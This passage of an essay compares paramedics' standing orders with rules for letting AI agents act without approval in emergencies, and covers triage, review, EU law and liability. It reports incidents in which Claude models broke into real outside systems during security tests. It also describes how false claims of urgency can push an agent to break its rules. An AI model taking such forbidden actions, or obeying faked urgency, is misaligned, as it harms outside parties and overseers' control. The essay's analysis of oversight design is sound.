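Ambulance services had to solve this problem long before AI. In the United States, paramedics treat patients under protocols that a doctor has approved in advance. Some actions in these protocols are *standing orders*, which a paramedic may carry out without calling anyone. For example, a standing order may let a paramedic give glucose to a confused patient with low blood sugar. For other actions, the paramedic has to reach a doctor by radio or phone first.

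Under standing orders, the doctor still makes a judgement, but does so before the emergency, with time to read the evidence and consult colleagues. Standing orders also suit how people behave under stress. Hou and colleagues describe a simulated heart emergency in which highly stressed paramedics still carried out well-rehearsed checklist steps but communicated less well, and calling a doctor depends on communication.

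Protocols work badly for unusual patients. The 25 American emergency clinicians whom Hou and colleagues interviewed also worried that AI would misread the context or reduce their professional freedom. A standing order therefore has to state when it stops applying and the paramedic must call.

Van den Bosch and colleagues point out that people can control a machine in the same way, by defining beforehand when and how it may act. In their study, the software with advance instructions did worst of the three designs, but participants in that round handed over the whole task, with only general guidelines and their own stated values to direct the software. That result may not apply to a standing order, which covers a specific action when specific signs appear and leaves the rest to people. Such an order is closer to the design that divided patients between people and software.

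### What a standing order for an AI agent would contain

A standing order should specify what the agent may do, which signs must be present, how long it may act and whom it must tell. The table compares a simplified ambulance order with a made-up one for software that ranks patients in a waiting room.

| | Paramedic | Ranking software |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permitted action | Give glucose, up to a set dose | Move a patient up to the urgent group |
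| Signs | Confusion and a low reading on the meter | Low oxygen on two readings a minute apart |
| Limit | One repeat dose, then call a doctor | Ten minutes, then a nurse must confirm |
| Who is told | The hospital that receives the patient | The nurse in charge, at once |
| Still needs approval | Any treatment outside the order | Moving anyone down to a less urgent group |

If a nurse doesn't answer within ten minutes, the patient should keep the higher rank while the software calls a second person. Moving the patient back down would treat a busy nurse's silence as a decision that the patient could wait. Permission for a car to cross junctions where the traffic lights have lost power, however, should end automatically when the power returns, because a car that treats a working light as a stop sign is dangerous.

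An order also needs a limit on the number of actions. Moving one patient up delays the others slightly, but moving up 30 patients leaves nobody with any priority. The software could be allowed to move up three patients an hour and need approval for any more.

In *Six Interventions for the Responsible and Ethical Implementation of Medical AI Agents*, Bisson, Voelker and colleagues (2026) propose that hospitals set conditions under which a human has to step in, such as a high-risk treatment or an irreversible outcome. This is a sensible default when there is time, but in an emergency, waiting can also lead to an irreversible outcome. Each condition therefore needs a deadline and a rule for what the agent does if nobody answers by then.

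### Keeping triage apart from treatment

Hospitals under crisis standards often give triage decisions to an officer or team that isn't treating any of the patients. A treating doctor is supposed to advocate for their own patient, and can't do that while also deciding whether someone else should get the bed. A separate officer or team can compare all the patients.

An agent that works for one patient or one user has a similar conflict. If a hundred agents each label their request urgent, the label no longer helps anyone decide which to answer first. An agent should report the facts, such as the patient's oxygen level and how long the agent can safely wait, and a separate system or person should rank the requests. That system or person also needs to track the total number of requests, because a single agent can't tell that many others have started asking the same question. Waymo's new alert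 tracks the total for requests about dark traffic lights.

Separating the two jobs slows the decision, because the officer has to learn the facts from somebody else. It makes sense when assigning an intensive-care bed, where the decision can take an hour, but a paramedic alone at a crash has to do both.

### Review afterwards

Standing orders make later review more important because nobody checks the action at the time. Reviewers have to see what information the agent had when it acted, or hindsight will make reasonable decisions look careless. In the remote triage systems that Longo discusses, logs may record that an operator approved a category but not how uncertain the category was. The operator then looks responsible for an error that the screen had hidden. Longo wants reviews to distinguish lack of competence, culpable violations and reasonable mistakes, since each needs a different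 response. Bisson and colleagues also want the log to record who could have overruled the agent.

Reviewers need a random sample as well as the cases that ended badly. Suppose an agent carries out thousands of pre-authorised actions a month and 1% are wrong. A random sample of 100 has a 63% chance of containing at least one error, and a sample of 300 has a 95% chance. The sample should also include cases in which the agent did nothing, since a failure to move a patient up the queue may never lead to a complaint.

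Because review after the fact can only improve later decisions, pre-authorisation is easiest to justify when a wrong action does little harm, as when software gives a patient higher priority than necessary. It can also make sense for a dangerous action if waiting is more dangerous. Public defibrillators, for example, analyse the heart rhythm and allow a shock without a doctor's approval, but only if they find a rhythm that a shock can treat.

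### The case for restraint

An agent that is allowed to act without human approval in an emergency has to judge whether there is one, and it can be mistaken or deceived. Anyone who wants the agent to break its rules has a reason to claim that a life is at stake. It is easy to write that a patient will die unless the agent releases a file at once, and the agent usually can't go and check.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models advises them to be sceptical of appeals to urgency. It says that if Claude thinks it should depart from what people have asked of it, it should favour cautious options, such as raising a concern or declining to continue, over drastic action on its own. It also says that pausing for human confirmation is most likely to be worthwhile just before a potentially destructive action.

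However, stopping can be risky. The constitution favours raising concerns before a task begins over abandoning it midway, because a half-finished task can do more harm than one that is finished or never started. Suppose an agent is moving patients' drug orders from one computer system to another and begins to doubt its instructions. If it stops at once, some patients may have orders in both systems and others in neither. It would do better to get every order into exactly one system and then raise its concern.

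Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. They discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, although Anthropic found no attempt to hide what they had done.

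Nobody was trying to deceive those models, so honest instructions can also mislead an agent. The incidents support restraint but not inaction in general, because an agent that discounts evidence that a situation is real could also dismiss a real emergency as a drill. When it is unsure, it should look for an action that would be acceptable either way. Alerting a nurse is useful if the emergency is real and a minor nuisance if it isn't, but disabling a ward's door locks could do serious harm if the report of a fire is false.

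The signs that trigger a standing order should also come from a source that the person requesting action can't change. A reading from a heart monitor is better evidence than a message describing the reading. Sensors can fail and intruders can alter data, but faking an emergency is still harder than it would be if a typed message were enough.

### The reply that waiting also harms

The main objection to restraint is that the case for it includes the harm an agent might do by acting but leaves out the harm of delay. Based on the earlier figures for cardiac arrest, a six-minute wait for approval would reduce a patient's remaining chance of survival by about 31%. In septic shock, the same wait would lower survival by less than one percentage point. A rule that always requires approval treats these patients alike, even though the wait is far more harmful in cardiac arrest.

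Anthropic's constitution accepts part of this objection. It says that waiting for human input can take a lot of time on long tasks, and suggests that Claude ask while it keeps working, or make choices that people can easily reverse. It also says that when a life is at risk, Claude should direct people to emergency services or give them basic safety information, even if the business using it has restricted what it discusses. This works like a standing order, since the action is specific, needs nobody's approval and does little harm if there turns out to be no danger.

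The dispute remains when acting and waiting could both do irreversible harm, no standing order applies and nobody answers. A defender of restraint would have the agent keep calling and take only actions that people can undo. As a critic would point out, this sometimes lets a person die whom the agent could have saved. But an agent with general permission to act in emergencies would also act in false ones, and every copy of it could make the same mistake. It is safer to keep that permission narrow and add a standing order when a review shows that one was missing, although the first patient in a new kind of emergency may then not get help in time.

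### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act classes software as high-risk if it triages emergency patients, evaluates emergency calls, or sets priorities for sending police, firefighters and ambulances. The rules for these systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU agreed in 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027.

The Act requires human oversight, but a person doesn't have to approve each ranking. Supervisors must be able to understand the system's limits, avoid over-relying on it, override its output and stop it in a safe state. Hospitals and emergency services must choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority. Standing orders can meet these requirements if a person can still step in. The requirement for a safe stop is harder to meet, because waiting patients are still at risk after the software stops. A hospital therefore needs a manual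 way of ranking patients and enough trained nurses to use it.

American regulators have focused on driverless cars that block emergency crews. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that Texas will require licences and emergency response plans. Leong's *NHTSA Slams Self-Driving Cars For Blocking Fire Trucks And Ambulances* (2026) reports that the federal road safety regulator is also pressing developers to stop their cars from obstructing fire engines and ambulances.

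### Who answers for errors

The AI Act sets duties and penalties but doesn't cover who compensates an injured patient. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software in products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Under it, a patient injured by defective triage software can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving negligence, but must still show that the software was defective and caused the injury. National negligence law still applies to hospitals and clinicians.

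Van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021) argue in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* that humans should be accountable for what artificial agents do, because the agents have no legal position, and that humans therefore need to exercise control. By the same reasoning, a person who had no real control over a decision shouldn't answer for it alone.

Longo proposes assigning responsibility by role. Engineers would answer for whether the screen shows uncertainty, operators for when they step in, commanders for the aims and acceptable risks, and the organisation for training and procedures. Standing orders make this easier because a named person has to sign each one. If a paramedic follows an order correctly and the patient is harmed, the review can focus on the doctor who wrote the order. Similarly, whoever approved a rule for triage software should answer for the rule, and the manufacturer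 should answer if the software didn't follow it.

Managers also determine how long the approval queue is. A manager who doubles the number of agents without adding staff to answer them makes approvals slower or more careless. If a nurse then approves a wrong ranking in the 18 seconds she has, the review should begin with the manager who set that pace.
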